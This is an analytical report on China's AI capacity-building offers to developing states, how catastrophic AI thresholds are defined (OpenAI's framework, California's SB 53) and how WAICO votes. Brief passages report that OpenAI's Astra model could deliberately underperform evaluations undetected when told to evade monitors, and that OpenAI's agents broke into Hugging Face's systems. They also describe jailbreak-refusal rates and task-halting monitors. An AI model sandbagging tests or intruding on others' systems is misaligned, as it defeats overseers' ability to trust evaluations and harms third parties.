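# China's AI diplomacy in the Global South and where catastrophic AI limits are set

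## What is a catastrophic AI threshold, and how can developing states affect it?

Since 2023 the Chinese government has courted developing states over how the world should govern artificial intelligence (AI). In October 2023 it issued a statement of principles, the Global AI Governance Initiative. It has since offered these states capacity-building, which means help with the skills, computing power, data, models and institutions needed to use and govern AI. On 16 July 2026, in Shanghai, 29 states signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a treaty body that China had proposed. In the same period, senior Chinese scientists signed statements with Western colleagues on what advanced AI must never do. The states that China has courted might help turn such statements into rules, or they might hinder that. Judging which requires knowing what a limit on dangerous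 AI consists of and how a country that builds no leading models could influence it.

### Thresholds, red lines and catastrophe

Developers test new AI models to find out what they can do. A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which somebody, usually the developer, becomes obliged to add protections, restrict access, or stop. The threshold is catastrophic when the danger at that point is mass harm. Some catastrophic thresholds refer to behaviour instead of ability, such as a model trying to escape its operators' control.

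A red line prohibits a capability, behaviour or use, whatever its benefits or safeguards. A ban on letting an AI system launch nuclear weapons by itself would be one example. A developer that reaches a threshold, by contrast, may continue once it has met the conditions. Campaigners often blur the two terms. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which urges governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026, asks for "clear and verifiable" red lines and in the next sentence for "shared thresholds". It defines neither, so two governments could endorse the text with quite different rules in mind.

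Nor is there an agreed amount of harm that makes a catastrophe. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy by which the American company behind ChatGPT manages its most dangerous models, the bar for "severe harm" is the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. California's legislators put theirs far lower. Their law on frontier models (the most capable of the day) is known as SB 53, and its text, in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines catastrophic risk by the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. All of it has to come from a single incident. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, a law firm's summary, lists the incidents that count:

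- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft in a human, with no meaningful human supervision
- a model's evasion of control by its developer or user.

An AI-assisted nerve gas attack that killed 200 people would therefore be a catastrophe under Californian law and fall short of OpenAI's bar.

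Both definitions exclude most slow harms. OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do with the tools of about 2021, and either immediate or irreparable. It removed persuasion from its list in 2025 because it did not meet these criteria. Gradual job losses and biased decisions probably would not meet them either. A government that worries mainly about those harms may want a lot of AI regulation but have no position on catastrophic thresholds, so its general support for regulation is weak evidence of where it would set them.

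### A threshold in force: OpenAI's Critical level

OpenAI sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three fields: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to speed up AI research. A model reaches High if it makes a known route to severe harm much easier, and OpenAI must then have safeguards ready before releasing it. A model reaches Critical if it opens a route to severe harm that has no real precedent, and OpenAI must then also have safeguards in place during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

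OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) defines a model as Critical for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them. The second is that, given only a broad goal, it can devise a new kind of attack on a well-defended target and carry it out from start to finish.

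On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra, its unreleased model. On 1 September, the company concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the level. In expert-led tests, Astra broke out of the protective layer of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user full control of the machine. In an automated test built on 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws.

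The designation obliged OpenAI to guard against malicious users and unauthorized action by the model itself. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more harmful requests. In its tests of attempts to get round the restrictions, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also added monitoring that can halt a task and limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. It delayed parts of Astra's development, but attributes a two-week pause in training to a separate incident, in which its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 3 September, two days after the designation, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra broadly and confirmed the Critical level in its *Safety overview* (2026).

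In practice, then, the threshold was a set of conditions that OpenAI judged it had met. The written commitment in its 2025 framework sounds stricter. OpenAI undertook to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards for that level. It also wrote that it expected to revise the framework before any model reached that level, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the revision was under way. OpenAI writes the threshold, runs most of the tests and decides whether the safeguards are sufficient. A group of its leaders makes a recommendation, top management accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the process.

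According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI warned that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. For a country with no leading developer of its own, a catastrophic threshold mostly means that a foreign company decides who gets the strongest tools, and when.

### Four ways in which a limit can be stricter

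One limit can be stricter than another in four respects:

- The level of danger at which it applies. A limit on models that can help a novice make a known pathogen is stricter than a limit only on models that can help an expert design a new one.
- The activities it covers. A limit on both development and release is stricter than a limit on release alone.
- How firmly it binds. A law with penalties is stricter than a policy that the company may rewrite.
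- How well outsiders can check it. A limit that independent inspectors verify is stricter than one for which the developer marks its own work.

OpenAI's framework is fairly strict in what it covers, since it extends to development, but its commitments are much less binding. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It must first confirm this rigorously and judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and it must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. These conditions do constrain OpenAI, but safeguards under a voluntary threshold with such a clause can still fall towards those of the least careful competitor, which is a good argument for limits that apply to everyone.

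Checking whether a model has crossed a limit is hard even for a developer with full access. When OpenAI's testers instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, though in other OpenAI tests it broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. If more models learn to underperform undetected, a limit that depends on test results will be only as reliable as the tests, and an outside inspector would face the same problem with less information.

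A coalition can tighten a limit in one respect and loosen it in another. For example, a hundred governments might declare a red line that applies to every developer in the world at a low level of danger, but is not binding and provides for no inspections. Another group might sign a treaty that has inspectors and penalties, but applies only at a very high level of danger and exempts armed forces. Neither is stricter in every respect. It is safe to call one package stricter overall only if it is tighter in at least one respect and looser in none. Any other comparison requires a judgement about which respects matter most. Legal force and verification probably deserve more weight than the level of danger at which a limit applies, because a government gives up very little by signing a low threshold that nobody can verify or enforce.

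### Who sets limits now

AI companies mostly set their own catastrophic thresholds, because governments have begun to legislate but have so far left companies to decide which capabilities are too dangerous. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that the law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations and separately defines large developers as those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish how they assess and handle catastrophic risk, but they choose the capability thresholds themselves. The European Union's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" above 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Californian figure, so it covers more models. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework to show how its practices line up with the Californian law and the European code of practice, and kept its own Preparedness Framework as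 the foundation.

OpenAI's leaders have since made a broader proposal. *People must remain in control of the future*, dated 30 November 2026, offers a starting point for shared safety standards and accepts limits on how capable superintelligence should become relative to people. A company's proposal binds no one else, however, and none of the limits described so far came from a developing state.

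### The developing states, the Group of 77 and China

Diplomats use "Global South" to mean most countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and the Pacific. Many are former colonies, and most are poorer than Europe or North America. The term has no official membership list, but the closest equivalent is the Group of 77 (G77), which 77 states founded in 1964 at the first United Nations conference on trade and development and which now has 134 members. They try to agree on common positions in UN negotiations, and the country chairing the group that year speaks for all of them.

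Developing states do not agree easily, and they may not agree on AI because their resources differ so much. India has a huge software industry. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates can afford very large data centres, while many small island states lack both the engineers and the electricity.

The Group of 77 (G77) lists China as a member, but the Chinese government regards itself as an outside partner, and joint statements are issued in the name of "the Group of 77 and China". The arrangement lets China align itself with a large bloc of states and gives the group a permanent member of the Security Council. Unlike nearly all the other states, China has companies that build AI models near the frontier. A catastrophic threshold would therefore restrict China's own industry directly, while for most of the G77 it would mainly affect which foreign models they could get.

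### What states without frontier developers can do

Developing states' most obvious asset is their number. Each of the 193 members of the UN General Assembly has one vote, and the G77 without China still makes up more than two thirds of them, enough to pass any resolution if its members vote together. A resolution on AI would be a recommendation, but it could open negotiations on a treaty. Much UN work also proceeds by consensus, which allows a determined group to get a sentence removed or withhold its agreement until another is added. Secretary-General António Guterres named red lines and capacity among four priorities at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI governance in July 2026, according to the research institute IISD. Developing states could therefore accept limits in return for help with capacity, or they could refuse any limit that looks like a way of keeping technology from them.

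Developing states can also influence thresholds less visibly, through technical standards. Countries have one vote each in the International Organization for Standardization and in the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. A standard might define what counts as an adequate test of a model's cyber capability. World Trade Organization rules generally oblige members to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, so a voluntary standard can become part of national law. But many developing states cannot afford the engineers and years of meetings that drafting requires, so they tend to vote on texts that others wrote.

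Governments can also influence developers as customers. A health ministry or tax authority that buys an AI service can insist on evaluation results or an outside audit. One small country's order will not change a developer's behaviour, but a common purchasing rule across dozens of countries might. Even then, the rule would mostly affect the products on sale, because a company could comply with it and still train any model it likes internally.

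Developing states can also affect a limit's legitimacy. If most of the world's governments back a limit, its opponents will find it harder to dismiss as a way for rich countries to protect their lead, and a government that breaks it will damage its reputation more. Legitimacy is the least tangible of the four channels, and perhaps the one where wide support from poorer states is hardest to replace.

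Developing states seem to have little influence over limits on AI development, at least for the next few years, because the United States and China could agree on a limit between themselves, or refuse one, whatever 130 other governments think. They seem to have more influence over limits on release. Once a developer publishes an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, people with suitable hardware can run and alter it anywhere. Limiting its use then depends on the authorities in every country where somebody does so.

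### The question in testable form

The evidence for what developing states want is their votes, the texts they sponsor, their written submissions and the terms they accept or strike out. Each can show a move on level, coverage, force or checking. It is harder to show that China caused the move. States that signed the WAICO agreement may have shared China's views long before China offered them anything, in which case their position would be evidence of why they joined and little evidence of China's influence. Comparing their position with what they said before October 2023, and with the positions of similar governments that stayed out, helps to separate the two. A joint statement by the G77 and China shows what both could accept, but not who persuaded whom.

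Without China, American and European governments and companies would still make offers to developing states, with conditions of their own. The question is therefore whether China's courtship leads these states to back stricter or looser limits than they otherwise would. It may make no difference, because they would take the same line on catastrophic risk either way.

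## What has China offered developing states since 2023?

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, at a forum for countries in the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. The same day, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson described AI as a source of both opportunities and "hard-to-predict risks" (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative*, 2023). China's Permanent Mission to the UN then forwarded the Initiative's text to the Secretary-General (*Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, 2023). The Initiative has no budget, targets or deadlines, but it matters because China has repeated its argument in nearly every offer since.

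### Access as a governance problem

Much Western AI policy concerns what developers might do wrong and which rules would stop them. China has also raised the problem that most countries can neither build advanced AI nor shape the rules for it. The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, ends by calling for developing countries to have a stronger voice and help in closing the gap in both AI and the capacity to govern it. On this view, a health ministry's lack of computing power is a sign that AI governance has failed, even if no AI system has harmed anyone.

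China also wants AI to serve sustainable development, and it wants suppliers to respect the sovereignty of the countries they sell to by obeying their laws. It says every country, whatever its size, strength or social system, should have "equal rights to develop and use AI". Under this principle, a one-party state has the same claim to the technology as a democracy.

The text covers safety as well as access, giving "equal emphasis" to development and security. China calls on developers to "ensure that AI always remains under human control" and to build systems that people can review, monitor and trace. It also proposes a testing system based on levels of risk, with different rules for each tier. Such a system could include a catastrophic threshold if it specified which capabilities belong in the top tier and what a developer must do on reaching it. China did not specify either, and it did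 not name anyone to carry out the checks.

In a more pointed passage on barriers, China opposes "forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI", along with technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures that disrupt the supply chain. This is clearly aimed at the American controls on exports of advanced chips to China, which began in 2022. A narrow reading would still allow limits on catastrophic AI risks, because a limit that all states had agreed at the UN would be neither exclusive nor unilateral. But any government that resents a restriction could use a broader reading to object to it. For example, a country without access to Astra's strongest cyber functions could call OpenAI's restriction a technological monopoly, whatever OpenAI's reasons for it.

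The procedure China recommends would also make it harder to agree on a firm limit. China calls for consensus, which gives any objector leverage, as well as a gradual approach and full respect for differences between countries' policies.

### The resolution, the plan and the Group of Friends

China then introduced a resolution on AI capacity-building at the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 1 July 2024, according to JURIST's *UN General Assembly adopts draft resolution to bridge AI gap* (2024). The resolution had more than 140 sponsors and passed by consensus with American support, ABC News reported in *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. China had co-sponsored an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI in March, and neither resolution is binding.

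In the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), member states resolved to narrow the AI divide and encouraged countries that can afford it to train people, share knowledge, set up joint laboratories and transfer technology. Qualifications weaken much of this. Technology transfer is "on mutually agreed terms", so the owner can refuse, and the joint laboratories are voluntary. UN agencies are to help within their existing mandates and resources, and the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to report on developing countries' difficulties, also without extra money.

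The Assembly's resolution covers only non-military AI and names no capability at which development must stop. It is a little more cautious about open-source AI than China's Initiative, since it mentions risks as well as benefits. It also calls several times for respect for human rights, a phrase the Initiative never uses. Reaching consensus seems to have moved China's position, at least as stated, somewhat closer to that of other governments.

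China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, first proposed a Group of Friends in a September 2024 speech, after this resolution had been tabled (Wang, 2024, *Promoting Development for All and Bridging the AI Divide*). Lingua Sinica's *China and Zambia Co-Host Inaugural Meeting of Group of Friends* dates the group's founding to 3 December 2024, and UN Web TV's *The first meeting of the Group of Friends* describes that meeting as a follow-up to the resolution. *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026), an essay for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, is therefore wrong to say that a Group of Friends of eighty countries tabled the resolution.

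China first found sponsors for a text that nobody opposed, and then set up a forum to keep them talking. The order affects what one can infer about China's influence. If eighty states had first organised themselves under Chinese leadership and then tabled a text together, that would have suggested a bloc able to draft and push through UN language on AI.

A group of friends at the UN is an informal circle of states interested in a topic, and it can't bind anyone. China and Zambia chair this one. Representatives of more than 80 countries came to the first meeting, and China Daily's *China-proposed group to boost AI cooperation* lists the United States, France and the United Kingdom among them, so attendance is weak evidence that a government shares China's views. China promised meetings, and the group has continued to hold them. The China Association for Science and Technology's *UN Hosts Meeting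 on AI Capacity-Building Cooperation, Co-sponsored by China and Zambia* (2025) reports one in New York on 6 May 2025 with over 100 representatives from more than 70 countries and organisations.

Wang's speech contained a more concrete offer, the AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All. He gave it at a high-level meeting that China and Zambia had initiated together, according to *Artificial Intelligence Capacity-Building Action Plan For Good and For All* (2024). The plan promised ten actions in five areas:

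- AI and digital infrastructure
- joint work on models and their use in industry, including open-source communities
- training and public knowledge of AI
- data, including material in more of the world's languages
- safety, through sharing methods of testing, certification and regulation.

Most of the commitments are phrased as things "China is ready to" do with others, which makes them hard to hold anyone to. The exception is a promise to hold ten workshops and seminars, mainly for developing countries, by the end of 2025. China had already held the first workshop with the UN Secretariat in Shanghai that September, with participants from nearly 40 countries.

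*Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao et al., 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, gives the fullest account of what China has done. It reports that the third workshop in the series opened in October 2025, with 38 participants from 21 countries. China then had less than three months left to reach ten workshops. Other Chinese bodies also run seminars on AI and cybersecurity, so whether China reached ten depends on which of them it counts.

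### The Action Plan of 2025 and Xi's pledges of 2026

In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang presented a longer document in Shanghai, the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025). Four of its thirteen points contain most of what it offers developing states. Among these, point 4 calls for faster construction of data centres, networks and clean power, and for support to help the Global South develop AI that suits local conditions. Point 5 proposes cross-border open-source communities to make AI cheaper to adopt. Point 11 makes the UN the main channel for governance and supports two new UN bodies, a scientific panel on AI and the Global Dialogue.

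Point 12, on capacity-building, encourages leading AI countries to set up joint laboratories, training programmes and shared datasets, and to hold events that match buyers and sellers in the AI industry. It also proposes platforms for the mutual recognition of safety assessments, in which one country accepts the results of another's tests. A small state could then rely on an evaluation it had no means to run. Of all the development provisions, this one could do the most to support a catastrophic AI limit, provided that the tests covered catastrophic capabilities and the small state had reason to trust them.

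China's delivery on the 2025 plan is hard to assess because the text mostly lists what "we need to" do, meaning everybody, whereas Wang had said what China would do. Both UN bodies now exist, and Yao et al. describe a scientific panel of 40 experts and the first Global Dialogue in Geneva. But the General Assembly created them, and China was one of many supporters. Asia Times reports that independent trackers found the plan's public details thin. Later that year, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs followed the plan with the *AI+ International Cooperation Initiative*, which again tied AI to the UN's development goals.

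Xi made another set of numerical pledges on 17 July 2026, the day after the signing of the WAICO agreement. *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, records three pledges for the next five years. China will provide 5,000 training and seminar places. It will develop AI application centres with six regional bodies: the African Union, the Arab League, the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), the main forum of Latin American and Caribbean states, and BRICS (a group of large emerging economies). It will also enable 30 countries to use MAZU, an AI weather-warning system. Xi spoke of preventing a "new historical injustice in AI", a phrase that presents unequal access as a wrong someone would be committing rather than a misfortune.

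Shared equally among the members of the G77 other than China, the 5,000 places come to only about 38 per country over five years, or seven or eight a year. That is still a large increase on the workshops, because to fill the places China would need to hold about 26 events a year the size of the October 2025 workshop.

The 30-country MAZU pledge is harder to interpret. Yao et al. report that by April 2026 the China Meteorological Administration had deployed the system in seven countries, including Pakistan and the Solomon Islands, and supported cloud-based versions in more than 40. Reaching 30 countries would mean more than quadrupling the April figure if only local deployments count, but China had already passed 30 before Xi spoke if cloud versions count too. Xi may also have meant 30 additional countries.

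On the same day, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, and other departments issued a further action plan covering eight areas, including data, computing power and talent. China Daily's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) also mentions a collection of ten case studies, the third in an annual series. So far the plan, like Xi's centres, has only been announced. The Strategist's *Keep an eye on China's AI governance offensive* says it is too early to tell how the centres will work out, or whether the six regional bodies will endorse China's version of AI governance.

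### Centres, contracts and training

Two AI centres for foreign partners already exist. The China-Laos AI Innovation Cooperation Center works on computing infrastructure, training and a national language model, LaoAI, released in September 2025. Commercial developers have little reason to serve a language as small as Lao, so this looks like a real gain, though the model's release doesn't show that many people use it. The other is the China-BRICS AI Development and Cooperation Center in Shanghai. Basu dates it to January 2025, while *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) puts its launch in July 2025. The two dates may refer to its establishment and its public opening. A centre in Shanghai is weaker evidence of new capacity in Brazil or Ethiopia than a centre in those countries would be.

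The record is weakest on funding. None of the Initiative, the 2024 resolution, Wang's speech, the 2025 Action Plan or the ministry's account of Xi's speech includes a sum for developing states. Wong and Fedasiuk, of the American Enterprise Institute in Washington, put Chinese digital infrastructure deals at more than $22 billion across 106 countries since 2017. But this figure covers six years before the Initiative, includes telecoms networks and surveillance systems, and combines contracts with investments. It measures Chinese firms' business abroad, only part of which involves AI.

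Much of Yao et al.'s account is also about company deals. Tencent is to invest over $150 million in cloud services in Saudi Arabia, Alibaba has opened a second data centre in Dubai, and a Cambodian firm has built a government cloud on Huawei's technology. Huawei agreed with Peru's government to train 20,000 young people, four times as many as Xi promised for the whole developing world, although the courses may be much shorter. Yao et al. count all these deals, and a fleet of driverless trucks at the English port of Felixstowe, among China's "international public goods". That term usually means something people can use without paying, so it doesn't fit a cloud contract.

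Some of the work fits the description. Tianjin University of Technology and other Chinese institutions supported AI training for Colombian teachers, with 125 in the first group. China Agricultural University set up a laboratory with a Brazilian institute for small farmers in dry regions. MAZU probably fits best, since weather warnings save lives in countries that could not easily produce their own. Yao et al. concede that some platforms and projects are still unproven in continued operation.

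Little of what China has offered concerns AI safety. The October 2025 workshop covered inclusive development, global governance, ethics, industrial uses and education. Safety testing was not a listed topic, though the governance sessions may have touched on it. The most relevant project is an AI safety network that China and ASEAN agreed in 2025 to launch in 2026. They want it to cover safety assessment, early warning of risks from models, deepfake detection and emergency response. If it works, Southeast Asian officials would get some practice in judging models themselves.

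The Initiative covers both safety and access, but most of the effort has gone into access. A government that had taken up everything on offer could run a chatbot in its own language and warn farmers of a storm, but it would probably be no better able to find out whether a new model could help a novice make a pathogen. It would still have to trust the developer, or whichever large state had done the testing, about catastrophic thresholds.

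### Why China makes the offer

Basu argues that China wants other countries to adopt its view that AI governance exists to strengthen state control. In his account, UN diplomacy makes that view respectable, while exports and training give China the material power to spread it. The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* makes a similar argument. The Initiative's emphasis on sovereignty is consistent with this account, and so is a cloud that keeps Cambodian government data inside the country. The resolution fits less well, because China accepted human rights language to get it adopted. There is also little sign that China makes training conditional on a country's laws.

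Basu doubts that China has won over the developing states. He wrote in May 2026 that they had not backed the institutions China proposed, but two months later 29 states signed the WAICO agreement. His statement is now out of date, though his doubt may still be justified, since a government can sign to get training places and ignore the rest. If he is right about China's motive, China would probably accept limits that each government applies at home and oppose foreign inspectors. Such limits could be strict in level and coverage, yet nearly impossible to check.

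Wong and Fedasiuk see the benefit to China as commercial. They describe three ways Chinese rules could spread: international standards bodies, regional agreements, and the sale of rules and equipment together. A ministry with Huawei servers and Chinese advisers may copy Chinese regulations because that is easiest. Chinese products would then comply from the start, while American firms would have to build a separate version or leave the market. In 2025, Chinese authorities filed 505 proposals with two of the main standards bodies, many of them on AI and the internet.

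What China has delivered so far supports the commercial half of this claim. Companies have done far more than the state has, and many of their largest deals are in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, where customers can pay. The half about regulation is mostly a forecast. Wong and Fedasiuk mention announcements of joint AI standards with Laos and Cambodia, but no country that has adopted China's rules for auditing training data. Singapore's national AI programme replaced an American model with a Chinese one, which at least shows that a government can use China's models without adopting its rules. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) suggests that the models also help China's diplomacy, which would get little attention if people didn't want to use them. If China acts as an exporter, it would resist limits on what its firms can sell or release, and might support testing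 rules that they already meet.

Wong and Fedasiuk also call Chinese engagement "more performative than substantive", and *From innovation to deployment* similarly concludes that China's promises of inclusion lack operational substance. This criticism is fair for the Group of Friends and a workshop for 38 people, but less so for MAZU or the Laos centre.

The *Nature* editorial *China is leading the world on AI governance* (2025) is more favourable. It argues that a global body to coordinate AI regulation is in every country's interest, and that governments should join China's effort while the United States has no national rules. Digital Watch's *China pushes global leadership on AI governance* adds that staying out risks fragmented safety standards. The case for joining could be correct even if China's motives were entirely selfish, but it assumes that China's effort is largely about regulating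 AI. Judging by what China has delivered so far, the effort is largely about spreading AI, so governments that join for the sake of safety would have to put safety on the agenda themselves.

The Chinese government says it is answering the call of the Global South. Its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, justified the 2024 resolution by citing the widening gap between North and South and the need to keep the UN at the centre of AI governance. The gap is real, and there is no evidence in the record that China's help is a sham. But the help is small for a country that calls unequal access a potential historical injustice, and China's diplomacy also serves its own interests. The resolution calls for a "non-discriminatory business environment" in AI. On the day the Assembly adopted it, Fu attacked a proposed American rule restricting investment in Chinese AI and chips, saying that such measures did not foster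 an inclusive business environment.

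## How does the World AI Cooperation Organization decide, and could it set a limit?

Unlike the rest of China's offer, WAICO is a treaty body with members, a budget and a voting rule, and it could keep working long after the current training programmes end. China proposed it on 26 July 2025, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from an association of post-Soviet communications authorities. Less than a year later, on 16 July 2026, Wang Yi signed the agreed text in Shanghai for China, alongside representatives of 28 other states. UN Secretary-General Guterres attended the ceremony and the next day called WAICO a "natural development" of China's 2023 Initiative, according to *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) from Xinhua, the state news agency.

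### Who has signed

Eight more states signed about two weeks later. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records Dominica's signature on 30 July and seven others on 31 July, bringing the total to 37. *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026), from the Shanghai business outlet Yicai (第一财经), reports that Guo Jiakun, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson, spoke of 38 founding members on 9 November. He did not name the 38th.

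Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries* names all of the first 29 members. The website is best known for cars and is an unusual source on treaty membership, but its list agrees with MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*, which also reports that ten founders are African and 12 are Asian.

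| Region | Signed on 16 July | Signed on 30 or 31 July |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
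| Europe and the Caucasus | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia |

These 37 include neither India nor any member of the G7 or the European Union. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, where Chinese firms have done some of their largest AI deals, are missing too. Apart from China, fewer than a quarter of the G77's members have signed, so WAICO can't claim to speak for developing states as a whole. More than 140 states sponsored China's 2024 resolution on capacity-building, but the drop is not surprising, because sponsoring a resolution costs nothing and WAICO's members will have to pay annual contributions.

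Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, suggests that some states will never join because they already have their own binding rules, such as the EU's AI Act. That may explain the EU's absence, but the United States has no comparable national law, and rivalry with China probably better explains its absence. Magliveras also mentions a suggestion that WAICO is an offshoot of BRICS. The resemblance is loose, since only seven of the 37 signatories belong to BRICS and India, a BRICS founder, has not signed.

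Ten of the first 29 signatories were African, or 34%, compared with 28% of the UN's members. A dialogue hosted by the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, included the mistaken remark that few African countries had taken part. It would be fairer to say that most African governments, including those of Nigeria and Egypt, have stayed out so far, since only 13 of the continent's 54 UN members are known to have signed. Another view in the dialogue was that the launch was largely optics. The best evidence on that is what governments have done since the ceremony.

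### Is the agreement in force?

A state that signs the agreement must also ratify it to become a full member, and under Article 15 the agreement enters into force once three states have ratified. China's legislature was the first to ratify, on 6 November 2026, in a one-sentence decision carried by the Beijing Daily (北京日报, *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定*, 2026). On 18 November, Казаков (2026) reported in *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* that the Russian government had accepted the agreement, which normally has the same legal effect as ratifying it. Russia's foreign ministry was then to notify China, which keeps the treaty's official records.

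It is unclear whether a third state has ratified. *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*, an article on the Russian business site Клерк.ру, gives 26 November 2026 as the day the agreement enters into force, but later gives the same date for the Russian government's decree. If the agreement does enter into force that day, a third state must have ratified by then, but if the date is the decree's, WAICO may still lack a third ratification. The article names no third state, and on 9 November Guo was still talking about the work of setting up the organization.

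The criticism that this is only for show therefore seems overstated, though not absurd. Two governments have taken legal steps that they would not have needed for appearances alone. The other 36 may be held up by slow legislatures and follow soon, or they may be satisfied with having signed.

### What members agree to

According to Magliveras, Article 2 gives WAICO four purposes: to develop AI that puts people first and is available to all; to widen international cooperation in an "open, fair, just and non-discriminatory environment"; to narrow the AI divide; and to address AI's risks together while promoting AI that is safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy. Any work on catastrophic risk would have to rest on the fourth purpose, which is broad enough to include it but does not mention it.

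Article 3 restricts WAICO to civilian AI. A red line against letting AI launch nuclear weapons would therefore fall outside its remit, as would any limit on what armed forces build for themselves. A commercial model that could help somebody make a pathogen or attack a power grid is presumably still civilian, because the developer made it for civilian customers. The same article gives the organization six functions:

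- running a platform that matches supply and demand for AI among members
- strengthening cooperation on capacity-building
- aligning and coordinating members' AI strategies, governance rules and technical standards, building consensus on policy and sharing good practice
- cooperating on AI science, including an open-source ecosystem
- promoting global AI governance and convergence with the work of the UN
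- cooperating with other international organizations.

The organization will have only two organs, a Council and a Secretariat. The Council makes decisions, meets in plenary session every year and elects a chairperson "with due regard to equitable geographical distribution". Magliveras found nothing about the chairperson's powers and expects the Council to define them in its rules of procedure. The Council may also create subsidiary bodies, so it could set up a committee on testing without amending the treaty.

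WAICO's members fund it through annual contributions, on a scale that follows their classes in the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, which has ten classes and an extra one for the least developed countries. The Council may also consider a member's level of development and ability to pay. Outside governments, companies and individuals can also contribute if the Council approves and the gift does not distort WAICO's purposes. WAICO may also keep "lawful revenue generated from cooperative projects", which Magliveras takes to mean that it could sell services.

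This arrangement is rather permissive for a body that might one day restrict AI companies. A Chinese developer could fund WAICO, find customers through its platform and have its models discussed by its Council, all at the same time. The condition about distortion gives the Council grounds to refuse such money, but the Council has to apply the condition itself, and a secretariat short of funds may not press it to be strict.

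Membership is open to every state. Magliveras found no criteria for applicants, though the Council must approve each application. A member can leave by giving at least a year's written notice and must still pay what it owes. Easy entry and exit should help WAICO grow, but they would weaken any limit it adopted, because a government that objected could leave within about a year.

### How the votes add up

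Under Article 7, the Council must first try to decide by consensus. If consensus "cannot be reached after every effort has been exhausted", it votes, and a proposal needs two-thirds of the members present and voting. A session is valid only if two-thirds of all members attend. China's 2023 Initiative recommended consensus for global AI governance, but China accepted a fallback under which it could be outvoted.

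The figures below assume that everyone who attends votes. The third column shows the fewest votes that can win when only the minimum number of members attends. The last two columns show what happens when every member attends.

| Members | Minimum attendance | Smallest winning vote | Votes needed if all attend | Votes that block if all attend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 | 10 |
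| 37 | 25 | 17 | 25 | 13 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 | 13 |

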